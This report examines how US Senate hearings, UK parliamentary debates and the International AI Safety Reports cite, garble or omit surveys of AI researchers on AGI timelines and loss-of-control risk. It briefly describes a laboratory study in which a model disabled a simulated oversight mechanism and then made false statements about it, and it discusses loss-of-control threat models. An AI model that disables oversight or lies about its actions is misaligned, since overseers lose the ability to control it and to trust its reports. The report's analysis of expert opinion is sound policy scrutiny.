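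NSTC used the survey mainly as an example of a method, and did not base its view that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" on the 2040 date. It thought such surveys most useful when researchers repeat them often enough to show opinion changing, and it suggested prediction markets as a way to get more frequent estimates. It also wanted officials to watch for milestones. When it asked workshop participants how the government could tell that General AI was approaching, some suggested success at broader tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person. Others suggested a single approach that unified AI's separate methods, or a solution to a specific technical problem, such as applying what a system has learned in one area to another. NSTC doesn't say how many people gave each answer.

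When the White House report appeared, Grace and colleagues had already collected the answers to the first Expert Survey, which was close to what the report wanted, but they did not publish them until the following year. Respondents gave dates for specific tasks, including translating languages (2024), driving a truck (2027) and working as a surgeon (2053). A White House report written a year later could have quoted this survey's 50% date for HLMI, 2061, which was 21 years further off and referred to a stricter milestone.

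### The hearing of 16 May 2023

*Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the printed record of the first hearing on AI oversight held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody in it cites a survey of AI researchers aloud or gives a percentage for the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers come up mostly as people who need access to companies' models and data. Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, with Josh Hawley as the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, the retired New York University professor whose sceptical article the British government later cited.

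Speakers were willing to cite research when discussing elections and local news, and the word "survey" does appear in the exchange about elections. Hawley cited a paper on whether language models can predict how people will answer opinion polls. He read out its title, named its four authors, said where they had done the work and how recently they had posted it, and summarised the conclusion. NSTC gave less detail about Müller and Bostrom in its main text. Amy Klobuchar cited a Northwestern University study predicting the loss of a third of US newspapers by 2025, and Marcus cited a count of about 50 websites generated by bots.

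Extinction came up when Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman said that the technology could cause "significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

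No senator asked how likely that was. If one had, a witness could have cited the 2022 Expert Survey, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. In that exchange, senators heard only one executive's past words and his milder account of them that morning.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us", and then to name two or three reforms. Because the danger was a premise, no witness had to defend it or estimate its likelihood. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits.

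The hearing also included little discussion of long-term danger. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Altman said that most of the discussion had been about current risks and that he thought this was appropriate. Most of the questions were about fraud, election lies, copyright and lost jobs, and the surveys' headline figures have little bearing on these topics.

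The absence of surveys applies only to what people said aloud at the hearing. The witnesses also submitted prepared statements and written answers, and Blumenthal added letters, a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute (an organisation that campaigns on AI risk) and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The government's plain-text transcript omits all of this material because the printed volume reproduces it as images, so searching the transcript for "survey" can show that nobody cited one aloud, but not whether the written evidence cites one.

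### What a signature counts

In May, the closest thing to a count of expert opinion was an open letter. Hawley told the witnesses that "about 1,000 technology and AI leaders" had called for a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development", and asked whether they were right. Marcus, who had signed the letter, replied that this was "not quite correct". He said that about 27,000 people had signed it, and that it called for a pause only on systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's newest model, and supported or was neutral about all other research.

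This was the clearest challenge in the hearing to evidence about expert opinion. Hawley gave too low a number, possibly because he was using an early count, and described the letter's demand too broadly. Marcus corrected both errors within a few sentences because he knew the letter. If a senator misquotes a survey median, there may be no respondent among the witnesses to correct it.

Hawley then asked Marcus whether he endorsed the moratorium. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of systems to about 100 million people until someone outside the company had reviewed them. When Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, later said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

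So at least one of the 27,000 signatories did not support what the letter asked for. The total doesn't show how many others signed without supporting it, or how many signatories worked in AI. The letter was evidence that many people were worried, but Hawley was using it to address whether AI leaders wanted development to stop. A survey question about the pace of progress would have been better evidence on that question, even with a low response rate.

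### Forecasts that sound like survey results

The witnesses at the July hearing were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Catastrophic risk was much more central to the discussion than in May, but again nobody cited a survey aloud, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). This text transcript also lacks the prepared statements, which may have cited one.

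Several remarks at the two hearings could easily pass for survey results in a later retelling.

| Speaker | Claim | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be "50 years" away | A guess, introduced with "maybe let's say" |
| Amodei, July | In two to three years there is a "substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack | An extrapolation from Anthropic's own study |
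| Bengio, July | "Many top AI researchers" now think human-level AI could be "a few years or decades" away | His own view and his account of colleagues' views |
| Bengio, July | Good regulation could make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of 100" | His own calculation |
| Russell, July | "Many researchers now see AGI on the horizon" | An impression of the field |
| Blumenthal, July | Superhuman AI is "perhaps just a couple of years away" | His summary of the witnesses |

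Surveys are best suited to testing Bengio's claim about his colleagues. He told the senators that systems like ChatGPT had led him and many other leading researchers to revise their estimates of when human-level intelligence would arrive. They had once thought it "decades or even centuries away", but it now seemed possible much sooner. In July 2023 no Expert Survey could have confirmed this, because the latest predated ChatGPT and its 50% date for HLMI was almost the same as in the 2016 survey.

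In the next survey, three months after the hearing, that date moved from 2060 to 2047. This is a large shift for a little over one year, and it supports Bengio on the direction of the change. It is weaker support for the short end of his range. Bengio had told the senators that a time frame of around five years was worrying, but the average forecast in October 2023 still gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Invitations also went to everyone who had published at certain venues, so the surveys can't show what "top" researchers thought. Later evidence indicates that Bengio was describing a real change in opinion, but the senators had only his testimony at the time.

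Russell's sentence about AGI is too vague to test, because "many" could mean a tenth of the field or most of it, and "on the horizon" gives no date. He immediately distinguished this from his own opinion, which was that language models were a piece of the puzzle but not AGI in themselves. He also put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and said that this was his own estimate.

In July, the closest anyone came to giving a probability of disaster was Bengio's "factor of 100", his estimate of how much regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI "showing up". He said the figure came from "my calculations", hedged it with "maybe", and added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially from people who ignore the rules. He gave no starting probability, and nobody asked for one. A hundredfold reduction would lower a 10% chance to 0.1%, or a 1% chance to 0.01%. The Expert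 Survey's control question had a median of 10% in 2022, but this does not supply the missing probability, because the survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment and a rogue AI might do far less damage than that.

Russell gave nuclear safety as an example of a firmer number. He said the designers of nuclear plants at first had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the requirement later rose to a million years and then to 10 million. He credited this to a real scientific understanding of materials and designs, but said the understanding of AI systems was still in its "infant stages". On that view, any probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, even if it comes from a survey of 700 researchers.

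Unlike a survey median, Amodei's forecast of two to three years rested on tests whose methods a senator could have asked about. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists testing whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It found that current tools could fill in some of the steps that are hard to learn from textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extended that trend to the systems he expected next. This was still one company's forecast, and it was about people misusing AI, not about when human-level AI would arrive.

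### Three forecasts become one

Blumenthal combined these forecasts during the second round of questions. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said of superhuman AI, and added that it was perhaps a couple of years off. He then described an AI that could develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own.

The witnesses had not said they agreed on this timeline. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and in his reply he put truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not by much. Russell had given no date. Bengio agreed with the call for countermeasures but said of the timeline that "there's a lot of uncertainty" and that it could be a few years, "but it could also be a couple of decades." His answer came within minutes of Blumenthal's summary and contradicted it, but so politely that nobody in the room remarked on it. Quoting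 only Blumenthal's sentence would therefore wrongly suggest that the experts agreed.

Even real agreement would have been among only three people, whom the subcommittee had chosen to invite. Blumenthal similarly said in his opening statement that "many more than just the three of you" had mentioned an existential threat. This was true, but it didn't tell legislators what share of the field had done so.

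Blumenthal and, seven years earlier, the White House's NSTC each cited an expert's mistaken prediction, but they drew opposite lessons. Blumenthal recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and took this to show that people underestimate what is possible. NSTC had recalled that Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade. It took 40 years, which NSTC treated as a warning against excessive optimism about AI. Anecdotes can be chosen to support either conclusion, which is a reason to prefer a collection of forecasts such as the 95 in NSTC's footnote.

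Blumenthal also said he kept hearing the word "scary" from people in Connecticut and around the country. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), an advocacy group's selection of quotations on global security risks, begins with that remark. It is weaker evidence about the technology than any of the witnesses' forecasts, but it is short and needs no explanation.

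### "Science fiction" in September, and a forum in December

At the third hearing, on 12 September 2023, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI "is science fiction, not reality." He argued that an AI system is a program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, so people will always decide how much power to give it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that neither Dally nor the two senators who spoke before him used a survey in their opening statements.

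A survey would have been useful here, because some researchers share Dally's view and others share Bengio's. In the 2022 Expert Survey, a quarter of those who answered the general question put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at zero, while the median answer to the question about control, which concerned the kind of event Dally called fiction, was 10%. A senator could have thought the field alarmed after hearing only the July witnesses, or calm after hearing only Dally. Dally also worked for a company that sells the chips AI runs on, and Amodei for one that sells AI models.

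Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke next and also mentioned science fiction, but he wanted Congress to make sure that the threats people worry about "remain part of science fiction and don't become a new reality". He proposed a safety brake, comparable to the circuit breaker in a house, for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid or the water supply. Smith did not mention Dally. His proposal makes sense only if control can fail, though neither man said how likely that was.

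Blumenthal's opening statement in September shows how a claim can change from one hearing to the next. He recalled asking Altman in May about his greatest fear, and said that his own nightmare was "massive unemployment". The question in May had followed directly from Altman's old remark about the continued existence of humanity, but the September account left out that remark and was about jobs instead.

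On 6 December 2023 the Senate held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", where researchers' estimates of extinction risk would have been directly relevant. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the forum that his remarks drew partly on his July testimony, which Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published in written form as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. The two statements should therefore count as one expert's opinion in any tally of how often the Senate heard from worried researchers in 2023.

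## Which survey figures have been quoted in the British and other parliaments?

Members of the British Parliament argued about the dangers of advanced AI in four sittings of the House of Lords and one Commons debate between July 2023 and February 2026. Two peers, one of whom did not believe in the danger, repeated a figure that recognisably comes from AI Impacts' 2022 Expert Survey. Neither named the survey or said how many people had answered. Most other speakers who wanted to convey expert opinion cited famous names or open letters, or referred to "many experts" or similar. No minister confirmed or corrected a figure for the risk of extinction.

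### A survey result from a podcast

On 24 July 2023 the House of Lords debated advanced AI on a motion from Lord Ravensdale. According to Hansard (2023), the official record, Lord St John of Bletso said he had listened to the podcast "The AI Dilemma" the day before and had been alarmed to learn that "50% of leading AI researchers believe that there is a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction through an inability to control AI.

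Lord St John gave no source apart from the podcast, but the wording fits the 2022 survey's question about losing control of AI. The median answer to that question was 10%, so his "50%" is correct, and he kept the words "or greater". He also kept loss of control as the cause, which distinguishes this question from the survey's more general one.

He did not mention that the question received only 162 answers, or that it covered disempowerment as well as extinction. He also described published researchers as "leading" ones.

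Lord St John then said he did not share "that alarmist approach", because he saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems for one kind of task. This does not really contradict the respondents, because the survey question was about future advanced AI systems. A researcher could answer 10% and still agree with him that today's narrow systems pose no existential threat.

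Lord St John added that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". The same ten words appear in a passage by ChatGPT in the briefing that the House of Lords Library (2023) prepared for the debate. Library staff had asked the chatbot to define the main forms of AI and printed its answer as an illustration. Lord St John may have been using ChatGPT's words to answer a survey of researchers. He may have found the phrase elsewhere, but his remark that generative AI could add trillions of dollars to the global economy also follows the briefing closely.

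Earlier in the debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its designers gave it "a 5% chance of crashing". He called this a well-known question and cited no source. His figure may come from a survey, since five per cent was the median answer to the general question in both the 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys.

The comparison shows that 5% is a large risk when the loss is irreversible, but it shows less clearly what the survey respondents knew. Aircraft designers would be judging a machine they had built, using test results and crash records, while the researchers were guessing about systems that did not exist. The designers in the comparison also seem to agree with each other, whereas the researchers' answers varied widely. A passenger who heard that the designers were that divided might be more frightened, or might conclude that they did not understand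 the aeroplane.

### The "majority" of January 2026

The second figure came up on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. According to *A pause on superintelligent AI?* (lovkush, 2026), an online selection of quotations from the debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to superintelligence causing "an outcome as bad as human extinction".

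Lord Strasburger said this sentence in the debate, according to Hansard (2026), and lovkush copied it exactly. But the claim is wrong, because the share was 48% on the general question, and the median on the control question guarantees only that at least half of respondents gave that figure or higher.

Lord Strasburger may have given the wrong year. His phrase "as bad as human extinction" resembles the abstract of the journal paper on the 2023 survey, and one of that survey's four risk questions would have supported his claim by about one percentage point. Alternatively, someone may have seen a median of 10% and taken it to mean that most people answered 10% or more. Listeners had no way to find out, because he did not name the survey.

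He also attributed the catastrophe to superintelligence, which neither the general question nor the control question singles out. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, but deadly if it arrives, would give a low answer to the control question and a very high one to a question about superintelligence alone. The substitution mattered more here than it would have in a general debate about AI, because the Lords were discussing whether to halt superintelligence in particular.

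The survey was also three and a half years old and predated the release of ChatGPT. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that what people mean by "AI" had changed hugely since that release. AI Impacts had run two further rounds by the time Lord Strasburger spoke. In the first, the share of respondents giving at least 10% on the general question had fallen to 38%, which is not a majority.

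His next figure is harder to trace. He said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. He may have meant reviews of expert surveys. The median answer to several of the Expert Surveys' questions is 5%, and published means for similar questions run from 9% to 18%. Pooling medians with means could therefore produce a range like his, but that range would not measure how far experts disagree.

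Lord Strasburger argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry, and 48% of respondents supports that argument as well as 51% would. But "a majority" suggests that the field as a whole has taken a side. A peer with no view of their own could reasonably defer to most of a profession, and would have less reason to defer to just under half of the people who answered one question.

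Nobody challenged the sentence. Half an hour later Lord Markham, a Conservative, said that "some very serious and knowledgeable people" talk about "risks of 10% or so". He may have been thinking of Lord Strasburger's survey or of the heads of AI companies, some of whom have given estimates of around 10%. He did not say which group the figure came from or what they had been asked, and he left out the words "at least".

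Lord Markham agreed that a risk of about 10% was significant, but he opposed a one-sided moratorium because he was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. Because lovkush's selection leaves him out, its readers miss this objection.

### One scientist's estimate, or a thousand signatures

No MP cited a survey of AI researchers in the Commons debate of 10 December 2025 on AI safety, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that the existential risk is "more than 50%". He also cited warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the 2023 public statement on extinction risk.

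Hinton's figure has a clear source, unlike Lord Markham's, but it has no deadline and no definition of the threat. It is also far above the median answer to the general question in the 2023 Expert Survey, which was 5%. At least half of the respondents gave a figure no more than a tenth of his. Hinton may be a better judge than they are, but MPs who heard only his estimate could not know that he disagreed with most of the people who had answered a similar question.

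MPs readily quoted surveys on other subjects. Anneliese Dodds told the House that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated, and she named the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as the source. She did not give the year or the number of people surveyed, but her citation was still more complete than any given for researchers' opinions in these debates.

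In July 2023, Lord Fairfax cited another single expert in the Lords, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. According to Lord Fairfax, Ngo saw a 50:50 chance that by 2025 neural networks would understand that they are machines and would design, code and distribute all but the most complex apps on their own. This forecast could be checked within two years, unlike an extinction estimate. When Lord Fairfax opened another debate on 8 January 2026, after the forecast's date had passed, he did not return to it and instead quoted an estimate by the head of Anthropic (Hansard, 2026).

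In the same debate Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park said that "hundreds of AI experts" had "recently" signed the statement on extinction. They had signed it in May 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

Open letters caused more confusion. Two peers and a House of Lords Library briefing gave three different descriptions of the people who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In a July 2023 debate, Lord Skidelsky told the House that "thousands of tech leaders" had signed it, while Lord Clement-Jones said "more than 1,000 technologists". The briefing's wording was "more than 1,000 artificial intelligence experts, researchers and backers", and "backers" could include people with no technical knowledge. Two months before the debate, Gary Marcus had told the US Senate that about 27,000 people had signed.

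Lord Clement-Jones added that another 1,000 technologists had since declared AI a force for good. He offered the two letters as evidence of how the mood swings, but they are compatible, since a person could believe that AI will do a great deal of good and still want a pause. In a survey, the same people can answer both questions, and many respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey were both hopeful and worried.

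In both January 2026 debates, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee appealed to the authority of other parliamentarians by citing a declaration from a conference in Kuala Lumpur, which she linked to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. The declaration called on parliaments to adopt common rules for AI, and she did not present it as an estimate of the risk.

### "Most experts" and the years 2040 to 2045

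On 3 February, five days after the moratorium debate, peers heard a contrasting claim about expert opinion. Baroness Berger had asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "most experts predict this to happen between 2040 and 2045, if at all" (Hansard, 2026). He did not name a survey or an expert.

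Peers had by then heard several dates in less than four weeks, all on the authority of experts or of no one in particular.

| Speaker | When | Whose opinion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Leong, minister | 8 January | "Some experts" | AGI could arrive by 2030 |
| Lord Clement-Jones | 29 January | "Many experts" | Superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years |
| Lord Leong | 3 February | "Some experts" | AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 |
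| Baroness Berger | 3 February | Nobody named | Superintelligence expected in "the next couple of years" |
| Lord Ranger | 3 February | "Most experts" | AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" |

In early January, Lord Leong gave 2030 as the date for AGI. In February, answering a question about superintelligence, he gave the same date for AI exceeding human capabilities, qualifying the claim with "some experts" and "could". Baroness Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years, which omitted both qualifiers and moved the date about two years earlier.

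Lord Ranger's claim is the most specific of the five, and the main surveys do not support it. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, around 2060 in the next three, and 2047 in the 2023 Expert Survey. Only 2040 falls within his six-year range, and it comes from the oldest survey, which also had the easiest milestone.

Even a median between 2040 and 2045 would not show that most experts expect the event in those years, because a median does not measure how many answers are close to it. The average forecast in the 2023 survey rises from a 10% chance in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the six years from 2040 to 2045 account for roughly 12% of the probability. The same calculation for the 2022 survey gives about 8%. These figures are averages of probabilities, not counts of people, but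 the probability is spread over so many years that it seems unlikely that "most" respondents settled on one six-year period.

The 2045 date may have come from somewhere else. Lord Ranger equated AGI with "the singularity", the point at which technological change escapes human control, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that for 2045. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister in the previous government, had warned peers in January that governments, companies and researchers use "AGI" for a huge variety of things. A claim about when "most experts" expect AGI therefore needs a definition of the term as well as a source.

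Lord Ranger's argument would have been at least as strong with an accurate citation. The 2023 survey's 50% date is 2047, later than the 2040 to 2045 he gave, and the same researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. He declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of more than 200 small British AI firms, and he used the claim to move from superintelligence to those firms' difficulty in winning government contracts. Lord Leong told him he was "absolutely right to highlight this issue", apparently meaning the contracts. The minister did not question Lord Ranger's dates or explain how they fitted with his own date of 2030.

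The vaguer claims are more likely to be true. By the same rough arithmetic, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI an average 16% chance of arriving by 2030, so some of them must have thought it a real possibility, as Lord Leong said. But "some experts believe it could" would be true of almost any date, and would still have been true if the average had been 3%.

Sceptics of fast progress used the same kind of language elsewhere. On 8 January Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said that "increasing numbers of experts" think language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. Lord Tarassenko was more careful on 29 January. He named people with a range of views on how near superintelligence is, from Hinton, who thinks it is much closer, to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off, with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in between. Peers could see from this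 how widely informed people disagree, which they could not have seen from a median. They could not see how many researchers hold views close to each person's, and Lord Tarassenko gave no count when he called LeCun's view that of "a minority".

### What ministers said in reply

Viscount Camrose replied to the House in July 2023. He said that some potential risks, such as superintelligence endangering humanity, "may be difficult to quantify and measure". He did not mention Lord St John's figure of 50% or Lord Fairfax's of 5%. Near the end he noted the "stark warnings from AI pioneers", adding "however uncertain they may be".

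A few minutes earlier, he had quoted a survey about the future himself. To reassure peers about jobs, he cited the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* by title and year, and said that 25% of organisations expected AI to lead to job losses and 50% expected it to create job growth.

It is fair to treat jobs and extinction differently, because employers know something about their own hiring plans and researchers have no comparable knowledge of extinction. But the jobs figures have a weakness familiar from the AI surveys, in that they measure shares of organisations rather than numbers of jobs. If half of all organisations each hired one person and a quarter each dismissed a hundred, the survey would give the same percentages and employment would fall. Viscount Camrose used the figures to support the view that AI could be "a net creator of jobs", but they cannot establish this.

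Lord Londesborough had treated economic forecasts more cautiously in the same debate. He reported that some analysts predict productivity gains of 20% to 30% and that others predict the loss of up to 30% of jobs, and called this "educated guesswork at this stage". No speaker gave both a range and a warning about reliability for the extinction figures.

Later ministers did not respond to the figures either. Kanishka Narayan, who replied for the government in the Commons debate of December 2025, did not mention Hinton's estimate. On 8 January 2026 Lord Leong did not address the estimate from Anthropic's chief executive. On 29 January Baroness Lloyd of Effra responded to none of the figures quoted to her, which were Lord Strasburger's "majority", his range of 5% to 20% and Lord Markham's 10%. She said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, and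 described the work of the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models.

No one corrected the claim, so anyone who searches Hansard will find it unchallenged. Baroness Lloyd could have pointed out that 48% is not a majority and that the survey was more than three years old, and her correction would have appeared a few columns after the mistake.

### What the briefings supplied

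Members often take their figures from briefings. In the debate of July 2023, for example, Lord Bilimoria listed the risks of AI in almost the same words and the same order as the House of Lords Library's briefing, which had taken them from an article on the *Forbes* website by the futurist Bernard Marr. Marr listed fifteen risks and put the existential one last, as Lord Bilimoria did.

Lord Bilimoria said PwC had found that 7% of British jobs were at high risk of displacement, a figure that appears in the same Library briefing and may have come from it. The briefing gave 7% as the estimate for the next five years, rising to almost 30% after twenty. He left out the timeframe and the higher figure, then asked the government to confirm that the overall effect on employment would be neutral. The omissions made the danger sound smaller, and they show that careless citation is not limited to surveys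 about extinction.

The Library cited no survey of AI researchers in its sections on the benefits and risks of AI. It took its list of benefits from a European Parliament article that mentioned legal liability among the risks. It cited the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and quoted BCS, the British professional body for computing, for the opposing view. Some peers followed the briefing closely, so if it had included the 2022 survey's question, result and number of answers, one of them would probably have quoted these in a speech. Lord St John might then have had a better source than the podcast he quoted.

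Select committees hear from experts at greater length, but the evidence they receive is not necessarily firmer. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a member of the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, said in the July debate that much of the specialist evidence it had received "is conflicted, lacks consensus or is short of factual support". Baroness Stowell of Beeston said that her committee, on communications and digital matters, would separate "hype from reality" in an inquiry into large language models.

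Baroness Stowell's committee wrote in its report of a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk. The phrase is almost impossible to fault, since it covers both a chance of one in a billion and a chance of one in two. Of those who answered the general question in 2022, only the quarter who said zero would disagree with it. Lord Strasburger told the Lords that the probabilities he had quoted were "not even near zero". A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster can learn something from his figures, despite their errors, but very little from the committee's phrase.

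The House of Lords Library prepared another briefing, on autonomous AI and loss of control, for the debate of 8 January 2026. It again contains no survey of researchers. The Library wrote that experts disagree about "when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk". On whether superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, it cited one magazine article on each side, which makes opinion look evenly divided whether or not it is. It relied on the first International AI Safety Report for most of the rest, including the statement that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control.

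## How do the international AI safety reports treat researcher surveys?

The International AI Safety Report is a series in which scientists review the evidence on advanced AI for governments. All three main editions so far tell policymakers that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The latest, from February 2026, cites two surveys to support this, one of them the 2023 Expert Survey, but gives no figures from either and does not say how many people answered.

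### Who commissions and writes the reports

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed in November 2023 to support the series. The British government commissioned it, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. Earlier in 2023, he had testified to the US Senate and commented on the British government's frontier AI paper. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

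An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its members for the interim report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined them for the next edition. Some members work for governments. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, for example, sat on the first two panels. The panel's comments shaped the scope of the interim report, but by 2026 its role was "technical feedback only". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, and the United States is no longer among them.

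The writers have full discretion over the content, including the sentences about expert disagreement. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summaries for policymakers. The writers could therefore have included a contested percentage without asking thirty governments to accept it.

### Named papers and a public statement

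The May 2024 interim report said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve consideration. As evidence of these views, it cited individual papers and the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. It noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed the statement, but that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. Few of the legislators who quoted the same statement described its scope as carefully.

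The interim report's section on loss of control contains no survey figure, although the results of the 2023 Expert Survey, which included a question about human inability to control AI, had been public for four months. The report cautions in general terms that expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance, but it cannot replace research". This is a fair objection to treating a median as a measurement of risk. But the section still relies on expert opinion, which it attributes to "some" and "others" without giving proportions.

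The report gives more figures for other kinds of survey. Its next section, on jobs, cites a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven OECD countries, in which around 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The report clearly had room for sample sizes, though there may be good reason to treat questions about jobs differently, as with the jobs survey that Viscount Camrose quoted to the Lords.

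The wording on the pace of progress is harder to interpret. In the executive summary, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These positions are compatible, since a researcher who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 10% chance belongs in both groups.

Elsewhere, the report says that "a subset of researchers" now believe sufficiently advanced AI agents could arrive sooner than previously thought. It cites three references but gives no figure. The Expert Survey could have helped, because its average forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 13 years earlier in the 2023 round than in the 2022 round. HLMI is not the same as an advanced agent, but this result would have shown readers that the change in opinion went beyond a few well-known people.

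### How the wording changed

The first full report followed in January 2025, with 96 contributors, up from 75. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) quotes the report's passage on loss of control, which has small changes from the interim version that affect its meaning.

| Edition | Positions the writers describe | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
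| Interim report, May 2024 | "Implausible"; "likely"; "low-likelihood" but severe | None given |
| First full report, January 2025 | "Implausible"; "likely to occur"; "modest-likelihood" but potentially severe | "Within the next several years" |
| Second full report, February 2026 | "Implausible"; "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of the potential severity | None given |

The third group's "low-likelihood" risk became a "modest-likelihood" one between May 2024 and January 2025. These experts may have become more worried, or the wording may have changed for editorial reasons. The new time frame makes the comparison harder. The January version covered only the next several years, so someone who expected people to lose control of AI in the 2050s would have belonged with those who thought it likely in May, but not in January. If anything, the shorter period should have lowered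 the stated likelihood.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 drops the time frame, and its summary groups the experts who think loss of control is likely with those who think it is just likely enough to deserve attention. A minister who read only this latest edition would not learn that some experts consider the event probable. It is unlikely that all of those experts had changed their minds, and the report does not say that they had.

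The first two editions also reported a "broad consensus" that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities to escape control. The 2026 report instead states directly that current systems lack those capabilities, and supports this with tests. In one laboratory study, a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done, but AI agents still reliably failed at longer tasks. These tests are better evidence than a consensus that nobody had measured. The Expert Survey could not have measured it, because its risk questions are about future systems.

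The interim report's contents list also includes a page headed "Differing views". The contents lists of the two later editions have no such heading, although *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) still says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

That edition opens with a note by Bengio about test results that OpenAI shared after the writers had finished. The company's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that "many experts, including myself," had thought out of reach until recently. Bengio gives no source for the other experts' views, but he admits that his own earlier opinion was wrong, which is rare in these documents.

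### A sentence that other documents borrow

The Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities from June 2025, with Bengio as first-named author. In its section on assessing loss of control, Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues state that experts have not reached a consensus on how likely it is. They support this by quoting the passage from the 2025 report, with proper credit, but the quotation adds no evidence about what experts think.

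The 2026 report in turn cites the Singapore Consensus, along with the British government's 2023 discussion paper and three other works, to support the statement that concerns about loss of control have deep historical roots. This is a different claim, so the reasoning isn't circular. Still, a reader of all three documents could easily mistake them for independent accounts of expert opinion, even though one quotes another and Bengio contributed to all of them. The House of Lords Library also relied on the 2025 report when it briefed peers in January 2026.

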